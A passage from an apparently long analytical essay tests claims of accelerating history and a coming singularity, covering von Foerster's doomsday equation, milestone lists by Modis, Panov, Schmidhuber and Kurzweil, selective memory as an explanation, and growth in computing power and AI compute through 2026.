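| 2010 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.9 |

The table shows why writers disagree about when the formula failed. MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) puts the failure around 1993, when population fell behind the original equation. Korotayev, who uses a higher constant, puts it in the early 1970s. The change had begun even earlier, since the percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, about when the paper came out. Shendruk calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that, by the formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

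The world population on that day was about 8.3 billion, based on the figure in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The United Nations expects it to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for.

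Von Foerster probably did not believe in his doomsday either. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume a fixed trend. He expected some kind of "people-stat", a population thermostat, and wanted humanity to build one before the planet's limits imposed one.

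The history of this equation is the best available evidence on how far to trust a fitted t*. The equation was based on population counts rather than anyone's opinion about which events matter, and it kept passing tests for some thirty years after publication. But the mechanism behind it had begun to fail within a decade. The number of people stayed near the curve for longer because a large, young population keeps growing after birth rates fall. The date was also much less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive version of the model in which a doomsday around 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits the data reasonably well.

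### Acceleration, turning point or S-curve

Kurzweil reads the milestones as a sign that acceleration will continue. In 2005 he placed the Singularity in 2045, a date he took from projections of computing power, not from this curve. Korotayev finds it baffling that Kurzweil printed a mathematical hyperbola a few pages after his milestone chart without noticing that the two had the same shape. The mistake matters because an exponential curve has no end date, while the hyperbola that fits Kurzweil's data has one well before 2045.

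If Korotayev's formula had kept working after the last entry in Modis's list, the Internet and the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995, the next milestones would have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026. Each recent entry on the list covers a great deal, and one of them combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. By that standard, it seems more natural to count all of modern AI as one milestone than to count deep learning as the milestone for 2012 and later advances in AI as the other three. Counting it as one would put history well behind the formula, though people may judge differently in a century.

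Korotayev treats t* as the sign of a turning point, around which acceleration gives way to slower growth, and does not expect an explosion. He thinks the slowdown began a few decades before t*. His main evidence is population. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which the number of people grew about 2.8 times between one of Panov's human-era milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by nearly the same factor. If so, the rate of milestones has been proportional to the number of people, and it should have stopped following the hyperbola when population did, in the early 1970s.

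This argument is more plausible than a bare extrapolation because it includes a cause, but the milestone lists can't confirm it. The last gap on Modis's list runs from 1950 to 1995, and the last on Panov's from 1950 to 1991, so neither list has a gap that began after the supposed turn. The argument also doesn't cover the billions of years before humans, when there were no inventors but the same curve fits. And it depends on the number of people continuing to limit the number of inventions.

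Korotayev also warns against reading much into the closeness of 2027 and 2029, which he attributes mostly to coincidence. Other attempts gave quite different dates. Panov, using his own method on his own list, got 2004, and then studied the slowdown of science and technology. Sergey Grinchenko got 1981. The American historian Henry Adams, who seems to have been the first to try, calculated in 1909 that the end would come in 1921, or in 2025 by a second method.

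Modis reaches a conclusion similar to Korotayev's with a different curve. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next event. The complexity added is then inversely proportional to that time, so it is the same quantity that Korotayev calls a rate. Modis plots it against the milestone's number, from 1 to 28, rather than its date.

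He compared two fits. In the exponential one, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last, so the gaps shrink by slightly more than half. This is the halving pattern again, even though Modis calls it exponential, because the horizontal axis counts events. The other is a logistic curve, or S-curve,

f(X) = M/(1 + e^(−α(X − X₀))),

where X is the milestone number, M the final total and α the speed of growth. Total complexity rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at M. The amount that each milestone adds follows a bell shape, with its peak at X₀. Well before the peak, the bell is almost identical to an exponential, so early data cannot tell the two apart. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes the same choice, between the first half of an S-curve and a run-up to a singularity.

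Modis gave the S-curve 70 per cent confidence and the exponential 30 per cent. He placed the peak at milestone 27.89, around 1990, beyond nearly all his data. The recent sign of slowing was the final gap, which was 45 years instead of the 25 that halving would have produced. He also preferred the S-curve on common-sense grounds, because the exponential would have all future milestones occur by about 2026. That objection is fair, but the S-curve has strange consequences too. Modis used its symmetry to conclude that the universe is about halfway through its life.

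Modis did at least make testable forecasts. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* two decades later, he reported that the exponential version had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had occurred. The S-curve predicted the next milestone around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The 2002 paper had put it in 2038, apparently because it counted the 38-year gap from 2000 rather than from the Internet in 1995.

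In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he dates it to 2023. That is 15 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the S-curve forecast, so it supports neither very well. Modis responded by fitting a new S-curve to a shorter list of 14 milestones that begins with the use of fire. The new curve peaks around the present and puts the next milestone near 2050.

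The last four gaps in this new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The two equal gaps look like a pause, which fits Modis's view that the gaps have recently been shrinking more slowly, but the latest gap is the shortest so far, so his dates show acceleration resuming. If every later gap shrank in the same proportion as the last one, the series would end around 2067. As in 2002, the peak and the decline are in the part of the curve that has no data yet.

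### World economic output

Economic output is an appealing alternative to milestones because nobody has to decide which inventions count, but it has also produced a failed prediction. Korotayev and his colleagues had earlier fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world output since the year 1 and got an end date of 2005, the same year the political scientist Rein Taagepera had found in 1976.

David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC and added random shocks to the hyperbolic model, so that it produces a range of possible histories instead of a single path. In half of its projected futures, output reaches infinity by 2047. Roodman treated the infinity as a sign of instability rather than a literal forecast. He thought the world economy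 could explode or collapse, and that a century of fairly steady growth makes it look more stable over the long run than it is. Growth since about 1970 has also been slower than the model would predict.

Robin Hanson, an American economist, had explained similar data without a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided two million years of output into three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Over a long enough timescale, a few such jumps look much like one smooth acceleration, but they imply a different future, because in Hanson's account the growth rate stays constant until something starts a new period. He tentatively suggested that another could begin within a century, with output doubling in days or weeks.

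Choosing between these accounts requires knowing whether growth was already speeding up in the thousands of years before the industrial revolution. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data are too poor to show this. Most figures for output before about 1500 are rough guesses at population multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. Without these guesses, the record fits a single jump over the past few centuries at least as well as an acceleration throughout history. His doubts also apply to the population curve. Korotayev checked that curve from 1000 to 1950 against estimates by the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, but for most of that period nobody was counting the people in most of the world.

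## How memory and selection can produce the same pattern

Every milestone list depends on someone's judgement about which events mattered. If people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, their lists will show acceleration even if history moved at a steady pace. Schmidhuber raised this possibility himself in the 2006 paper that presents his list of human history.

### Forty thousand years in powers of two

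Schmidhuber counts back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes, doubling the distance from 2040 at each step. He says the entries on his list are the subjects of the major chapters in history books, and he gives each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent".

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | 10 per cent margin (years) | Some of the events he lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 38,900 BC | 4,096 | Modern humans spread from Africa |
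| 256 | 18,400 BC | 2,048 | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | 1,024 | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | 512 | Sumer, Egypt, writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | 256 | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | AD 760 | 128 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | 64 | Mongol Empire, European printing, voyages of exploration, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | 32 | Enlightenment, first steam engines, first flying machines |
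| 2 | 1880 | 16 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | 8 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | 4 | Personal computers, the Web |

Some of these fit very well. Athens became a democracy around 508 BC, about a dozen years from the date on the scale. But the Mongol Empire was at its largest around 1280 and the Reformation began in 1517, so both miss 1400 by nearly twice the margin he allows. The Web misses 2000 by ten years, unless he means when most people started using it.

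Even the stated margin is generous. On a scale where every doubling has the same length, a band from 10 per cent below a point to 10 per cent above it covers

ln(1.1/0.9)/ln 2 = 0.29,

or 29 per cent of the distance to the next point. An event dropped at random on the scale therefore has a 29 per cent chance of counting as a match. If a compiler has n events to choose from for each entry, the chance that at least one of them matches is 1 − 0.71ⁿ.

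| Candidate events per entry | Chance of filling one entry | Chance of filling all eleven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | about one in a million |
| 3 | 64% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 82% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 69% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99% |

Schmidhuber's entry for 1400 alone names about nine developments. In his conference talk that year, he also added the end of the Cold War to the entry for 2000, so more candidates were available. Widening the margin to 25 per cent, which would include the Web, makes matching easier still, because the bands then cover 74 per cent of the scale.

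The Stone Age offers fewer candidate milestones, but other compilers have chosen different ones. Schmidhuber lists the bow and arrow, while Modis lists techniques for starting fire near the same date. Panov lists no milestone between about 40,000 years ago and the beginnings of agriculture.

The match with powers of two is thus weak evidence for halving. But the calculation assumes that candidate events are spread evenly over the scale, so that the 57 years around 1960 contain as many as the 14,500 years around 18,400 BC. For that to be true, either history must have sped up or people must have forgotten most of what happened in the earlier period.

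Schmidhuber also gives readers a reason to distrust his choices. He was born in 1963, admits he is very interested in witnessing the Omega point, and says he should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He writes that this may lead him to uncover patterns that fit his desires and ignore others. The choice between Zuse and Gödel in his computing list matters because it moves the end from 2040, when he would be 77, to 2049, when he would be 86.

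### Equal space for longer and longer periods

His alternative explanation is that individuals, and societies in their history books, give the same amount of memory to periods that get exponentially longer as they go back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from four to eight. Only a few events are remembered, and they always seem to come faster towards the present. He thinks this may be why there have always been prophets who say the end is near.

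He illustrates the idea with an imaginary historian in 1525, who looks back on European printing around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps keep halving, history converges around 1540. The historian would also have had in mind other events that seemed important then but that people have mostly forgotten.

Modern lists group breakthroughs from that period into single entries. Modis puts the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method into one milestone. Panov has one entry for the whole century from 1450 to 1550. Schmidhuber puts all three of the historian's events into his entry for 1400. He invented the historian and knew that the dates would fit, so his example shows only that someone in 1525 could have found the pattern.

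A little mathematics shows why the end always seems near. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, and that a compiler in year T remembers one event for each doubling of age. The remembered events are then 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years old, and so on. After an event of age a, the next one on the list comes a/2 years later, so the rate of events in year t appears to be

2/(T − t).

This is the same hyperbola Korotayev fitted to the milestone lists, with the constant of 2 that corresponds to halving. Its end date is T, the year the compiler made the list. If the compiler remembers m events per doubling instead of one, the constant becomes 1/(1 − 2^(−1/m)), but the end date stays the same.

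By this rule, a compiler in 1800 would list events from 1790, 1780, 1760, 1720, 1640 and 1480. A compiler in 2000 would list events from 1990, 1980, 1960, 1920, 1840 and 1680. The later list omits all four eighteenth-century events on the earlier one, yet both compilers would see history converging on their own time.

The end dates of real lists are usually somewhat later than the lists themselves. Korotayev's fits give 2029 for Modis's list, published in 2002, and 2027 for Panov's, presented in 2003. A small change to the rule can account for this gap. Historians hesitate to call something a turning point until a few decades have passed, so the most recent events may get less space than the rule implies. If the apparent rate is C/(a + s), where s is a number of years reflecting this caution, the end date moves from T to T + s. A value of about 25 years would fit both lists, but the hypothesis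 doesn't fix s in advance, so the match is not evidence for it.

Schmidhuber mentions another kind of forgetting, which he calls similar, in which all events older than n years share an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. But this rule would produce a very different list. If the oldest event were 40,960 years old, the second would be half that age, the third a third of it, and so on, so the list would need 512 entries to reach an event 80 years old, whereas his has ten. The apparent rate of events would also vary with the inverse square of their age, an exponent of 2, while the exponents in Korotayev's fits are very close to 1. Of the two rules, only the one that gives each doubling of age equal space reproduces the lists people have made.

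### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate the acceleration of history a century before Schmidhuber. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he started with world coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He then checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire 30,000 horsepower for a small sum, and halving this every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

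He had no such figures from before 1820. For the eighteenth century, he wrote, theory "may assume what it likes", perhaps a doubling every 25 or 50 years, and he tentatively carried the same rate back to 1400. His measurements show a constant doubling time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The shift from slow to fast doubling lies entirely in the period for which he was guessing. He then predicted that every American living in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

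Five years later Adams had a formula that gave the progress of thought an end date. "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. Adams dated the mechanical phase from 1600, the time of Galileo and Bacon, to 1900. By the formula, those 300 years followed a religious phase of 90,000 years and preceded an electric phase of about 17.5 years, ending in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

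If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same arithmetic put the limit of thought at about 2025. Adams called the effect on the last term negligible. The length of the last phase does barely change, but its date moves by more than a century. He also thought a physicist might end the mechanical phase around 1870, when the dynamo arrived. He did not work out that thought would then have reached its limit in about 1890, well before he wrote the essay.

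The formula has a worse fault, which is that its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years, and the square root of 60 months is under eight months. The formula would have put the limit of thought in 1905 if Adams had counted in months, and in about 2205 if he had counted in centuries. The halving pattern doesn't have this problem, since half of an interval is the same length in any unit.

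Adams is a poor test of the memory hypothesis, although he resembles the imaginary historian of 1525. Both place the latest turning point nine years before their own time and the end within the next fifteen years. But Adams's phases of 90,000, 300 and 17 years shrink far faster than they would if each doubling got equal space. His expectation also came before his formula. Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor* quotes a letter he wrote to his friend John Hay in November 1900, after spending hours watching the dynamos at the Paris Exposition. In it, Adams said that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up the speed.

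Few of his contemporaries seem to have felt this way. Hatch surveyed popular magazines from 1893 and 1900 and found that most articles on electricity treated it, rather complacently, as one more example of progress. Adams may still have been right about 1900. Modis's list, made a century later, has a milestone there for modern physics, electricity, cars and aeroplanes, but none at 1917 or 1921.

### Kurzweil's charts

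The best-known modern chart of this kind is in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The chart plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line that runs from the origin of life, which came two billion years before the first complex cells, to the personal computer, which came 14 years before the Web.

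In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum accepted much of Kurzweil's argument but complained that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart. A logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates, and he said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

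The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the complaint further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay for his site The Technium. He argued that the chart would have looked the same if drawn on almost any date, so a version from 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800.

Kelly is right about how the chart works. If every gap is proportional to its distance from the present, the gaps reach zero at the present, whatever year that is. But Franklin's points would have fallen on such a line only if he had chosen his own events. The last two milestones before 1800 on Modis's list are the Renaissance, dated to about 1461, and the industrial revolution in 1775. They are 314 years apart, and if each later gap is half the one before, the gaps reach zero in 2089. To get an end date of 1800, Franklin would have needed more events from his own century, which a compiler in 1800 would probably have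 included. Cutting a modern list off at an earlier date therefore does not test the memory hypothesis, because the modern compiler has already left out events that people have since forgotten.

Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, rather than a literal infinity. Smooth exponential growth can still transform the world once the numbers are large. When the network that became the Internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but a doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed ordinary life. This is a fair defence of his forecast, which he based on computing power. The milestone chart is then useful only as evidence that change sped up in the past, and selective memory could create that appearance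 even if change had not sped up.

Modis has also criticised the charts, although Kurzweil took one of them from Modis's work. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis says that Kurzweil fails to verify his data carefully or estimate the uncertainties. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve. That objection concerns the future and doesn't dispute the past acceleration. But in a note to his milestones in the same chapter, Modis explains that the dates are generally averages of clustered events. A compiler therefore shapes the pattern both by choosing the events and by deciding which of them to combine.

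### What agreement between lists can show

To answer the charge that he picked his events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The line grew thicker because the lists disagree about dates, but it stayed straight. This makes it unlikely that his own choices created the trend. But the lists provide less independent evidence than fifteen separate sources would, because at least ten are also sources that Modis used and two more are Modis's own.

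Panov and Modis are a better case because they worked separately and from different sources. Korotayev found only one milestone with more or less the same name and date on both lists, yet almost the same curve fits both. He takes this as a sign of a real regularity in history.

The two men's lists would agree whether important events really did become more frequent or each man simply gave equal space to each doubling of time before the present. In the first case, any reasonable sample of events would show the increase, so different lists should give the same curve. In the second, the lists would give the same curve even if they contained different events, because equal space for each doubling fixes only how the entries are spaced. They would also give nearly the same end date, because the men finished them about a year apart.

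Each compiler's result is the truth, plus a bias that all the compilers share, plus that person's own errors. Combining more lists averages out the individual errors but not the shared bias, so a hundred lists from 2003 would only measure the truth plus the bias more precisely. Schmidhuber made this objection to Kurzweil in 2006, pointing out that all of Kurzweil's historians were contemporaries and that people of past ages might have held quite different views. Shared assumptions about the past also affect debates about AI's future. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates of this kind are largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and less about the technologies themselves.

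Fading memory cannot easily explain the biological entries in the long lists. Nobody remembers the Cambrian explosion, and compilers know about it from fossils, so forgetting would have to work differently for biology than for the Reformation. Selection by relevance could explain these entries instead. The four milestones that Modis lists between 30 million and 2 million years ago all concern apes or people: the first hominids, the first orangutan, the split between chimpanzees and humans, and the first stone tools. A compiler who cared about whales or grasses would divide the same period quite differently. People follow their own ancestry and draw finer distinctions as the story gets closer to themselves, which could crowd the entries towards the present much as memory does. It is hard to say how much of the curve this explains, because the first two billion years of life on Earth probably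 were slower than the last 500 million by most standards, including those not centred on humans.

### How to tell acceleration from memory

Suppose that important events happened at a rate r(t) in year t, and that people still list a fraction f(a) of them after a years. A list made in year T then shows events at the rate

r(t) × f(T − t).

A single list shows only the product of r and f. If r is constant and f falls in proportion to 1/a, the list looks the same as if r had risen and nobody had forgotten anything.

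Lists compiled in different years can separate the two, because r depends on an event's date and f depends on its age. Events from around 1725 were 75 years old in 1800 and 275 years old in 2000, but their true rate is the same for both lists. If memory explains the whole pattern, the 2000 list should contain about 27 per cent (75/275) as many of these events as the 1800 list. If it contains just as many, forgetting can't be the cause.

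The end dates offer another test. Under the memory hypothesis, later lists should give later end dates, while a real convergence would keep the date roughly the same. If the gaps between turning points had been halving towards 2040, a historian in 1525 should have found the last two turning points more than 500 years apart, so gaps of 48 and 24 years would have been far too short.

A fair comparison would need chronologies of similar length and purpose, because a longer book can include more events. It would also have to allow for later discoveries, since a chronicler in 1525 couldn't have listed Stone Age inventions that archaeologists had not yet found. The few cases here fall well short of such a study. Schmidhuber made up the historian of 1525, and Adams is a single writer with an odd formula. People who looked for a pattern and found no approaching end also had less reason to publish.

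Compilers of milestone lists could also run the test forwards, by writing down now what counts as a milestone and asking people to apply the same rule in 2050 and 2100. If later compilers combine the Web, smartphones and language models into a single entry, as modern ones combined printing, America and the Reformation, then the recent crowding of milestones was partly an effect of our closeness to them in time. But the result would come too late to help anyone judge a forecast for 2040.

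Measured quantities are more useful for now, because figures recorded at the time, such as Adams's tonnes of coal, do not shrink as people forget. Kurzweil told both Drum and Kelly that his chart of how quickly people adopted communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, was better for extending trends. In his book he says the Web reached a quarter of the population in advanced countries within about a decade. Such figures avoid the problem of memory, but someone still has to choose the technologies and interpret the numbers. For example, telephone companies had to string wires to every house, while the early Web could use existing telephone lines.

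## The growth of computing power

Computing power is the best-measured part of Schmidhuber's argument. The prices and speeds of old machines are known, so nobody has to judge how important each machine was. Computing power has grown extraordinarily fast since the 1940s, but there is little sign that its doubling time keeps getting shorter, as an Omega point would require.

### What a calculation has cost since 1850

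Price-performance is the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys. It differs from the speed of the fastest computer, which also rises when somebody pays for a bigger machine.

Tracking price-performance over a century or more means comparing devices that did quite different jobs. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 of them, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured their speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so he rated these by how long an addition took. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with one of its calculators added up a column of figures six times as fast as by hand. For computers from the war to about 1975, Nordhaus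 used a formula that combines memory, the length of the numbers a machine handles, and the time it needs for calculation, input and output. For later computers he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs for tasks such as chess, image recognition and fluid dynamics.

He then turned each purchase price into an hourly cost. With interest at 10 per cent a year, depreciation at another 10 per cent and 2,000 hours of use, a $10,000 machine costs

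10,000 × (0.10 + 0.10)/2,000 = $1 per hour,

plus running costs. Dividing the hourly cost by the machine's speed gives the price of computation.

Nordhaus's index links several measures end to end, so errors could build up. As a check, a colleague had a desktop computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this simple test, compared with 410 billion times in the index. The figures from before 1945 are much less reliable, because estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three.

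Adjusted for inflation, the price of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after 1944, the year the trend most likely changed. The table converts Nordhaus's growth rates into doubling times and gains per decade.

| Period | Doubling time of price-performance | Gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | about 115 years | 1.06-fold |
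| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 440-fold |

The first row is uncertain. When Nordhaus instead compared typical machines from each period, he got gains of around 3 per cent a year before the war, about as fast as the whole economy grew. By either method, growth jumped in the 1940s, when electronics replaced gears and relays. The doubling time then lengthened for forty years before it fell below one year. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, which does not fit hyperbolic growth.

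The last two rows help explain why Schmidhuber assumed a thousandfold gain per decade in 2006. Their growth rates fall on either side of that figure, but they are also the two highest in the series.

### Moore's law and the end of easy speed

Schmidhuber attributed the thousandfold gain to Moore's law, which describes only the number of transistors on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that this number had been doubling every year. Ten years later he changed the period to two years. Doubling every two years gives only a factor of 32 per decade, and transistor counts do not directly measure speed or price. Rapid progress in computing also began some twenty years before Moore's observation.

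As transistors shrank, each one used less power, so a chip of a given size could hold more of them and run them faster without getting hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. Chips could no longer run much faster without overheating, so manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up only work that can be split into parts.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They found that after about 2005, ordinary processors improved more slowly at finishing a single task. The number of tasks they could complete in a given time kept growing at the old rate until about 2015, then slowed too. Overall performance rose about a hundredfold from 2000 to the early 2020s. Even Schmidhuber's most cautious assumption was a hundredfold increase per decade, although his figure was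 for computing power per euro.

Neural networks largely avoided this problem. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small processors can share that work. Graphics chips already had such processors, because drawing a picture also means doing the same calculation for many points at once. The growth in computing power that matters most for AI therefore shifted from ordinary processors to specialised ones.

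### Was the growth faster than exponential?

Four researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT tested whether information technology has grown exponentially or faster. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used six series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. These cover data storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured both by raw performance and by performance per dollar or unit of cost. They kept only the record-breaking machines and fitted the formula

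y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the speed. The important number is λ. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the bracket reaches zero at a finite date and y becomes infinite there. The hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to the milestone lists is the case λ = −1. With a negative λ, the doubling time falls by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year, so at λ = −0.1 it would get 25 days shorter each year.

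The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential. This is the best statistical support for acceleration in the argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of great events. But the estimated dates at which the curves become infinite were far too uncertain to be useful.

Curves that never become infinite can also fit the data. Nagy and colleagues tried two exponentials joined at whichever point gave the best fit. After a penalty for the extra parameters, this scored better than the hyperbolic formula in five of the six series, but the margins were too small to be decisive. They also tried Kurzweil's version, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and it scored almost as well.

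The choice resembles the one between Roodman's hyperbola and Hanson's sequence of steady periods for the world economy. Any smooth formula fitted to a series that grows slowly until 1940 and then doubles every year or two will show faster-than-exponential growth, even if growth after 1940 is perfectly steady. Nagy and colleagues used a database published in 2006, so they also had no data from the years when improvement in ordinary processors slowed. They distrusted the two-piece curve for forecasting because a trend that can break once can break again, as this one probably has.

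Moore's law describes improvement as a function of time, but the improvement may depend instead on how much is produced. Under Wright's law, which comes from aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In a later study, members of the same group compared the two laws across many technologies, and MIT News reported that they fitted past data equally well. That can happen when production grows exponentially, because the two laws then predict the same thing. Their predictions differ if buyers spend less on chips, since under Wright's law computing power per dollar would then improve more slowly.

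### Cheaper chips, more spending and larger training runs

The best recent figures on AI hardware come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. It estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more computing power each year (likely range 36 to 66 per cent), a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI measures computing power by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so one 16-bit operation counts the same as two 8-bit ones.

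At 49 per cent a year, performance per dollar rises 54-fold in ten years. This is faster than in either decade between 1965 and 1985 but far slower than from 1985 to 2006. The rate seems to have been fairly steady for some time. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also a gain of 49 per cent a year. Part of a chip's price is the seller's profit. Google pays only its manufacturing partners for the chips it designs, and one of these chips gives more than twice as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025.

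Total computing power has grown much faster, because companies have also spent more. Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had grown roughly sixfold. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from under five months to about nine, whereas hyperbolic growth requires it to shorten. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

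Adding up Epoch's quarterly figures separates better chips from bigger budgets.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 39 | | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

In 2024 nearly all the growth in computing power came from higher spending. In 2025 better chips contributed slightly more than higher spending did, because buyers switched to a new generation. Over the two years, spending rose about fivefold and performance per dollar slightly more than doubled.

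Some uses of computing power have grown faster than the total. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Individual companies can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. No company can outpace the industry indefinitely, because one that had all the world's chips could grow only as fast as the industry.

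The computation used in training runs has grown much faster than chips have improved. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the computation used to train notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grew more than ten-billion-fold by 2026. A 49 per cent annual improvement in chips alone would have produced about 600-fold growth over the same period. Developers made up the difference mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer.

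The largest training runs may now be growing more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ by the usual estimate, so growth between the two was about threefold a year. The comparison is rough because about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

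Spending is the part most likely to hit a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations within months. Companies can borrow or raise money from investors to spend more, but spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. If budgets stopped growing, growth in computing power would slow towards the rate at which chips improve.

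### Matching one brain, and all of them

Schmidhuber forecast that a single machine would match the computing power of one human brain by 2015 and that of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. For the 2015 date, he cited only "frequent estimates" that relied on Moore's law.

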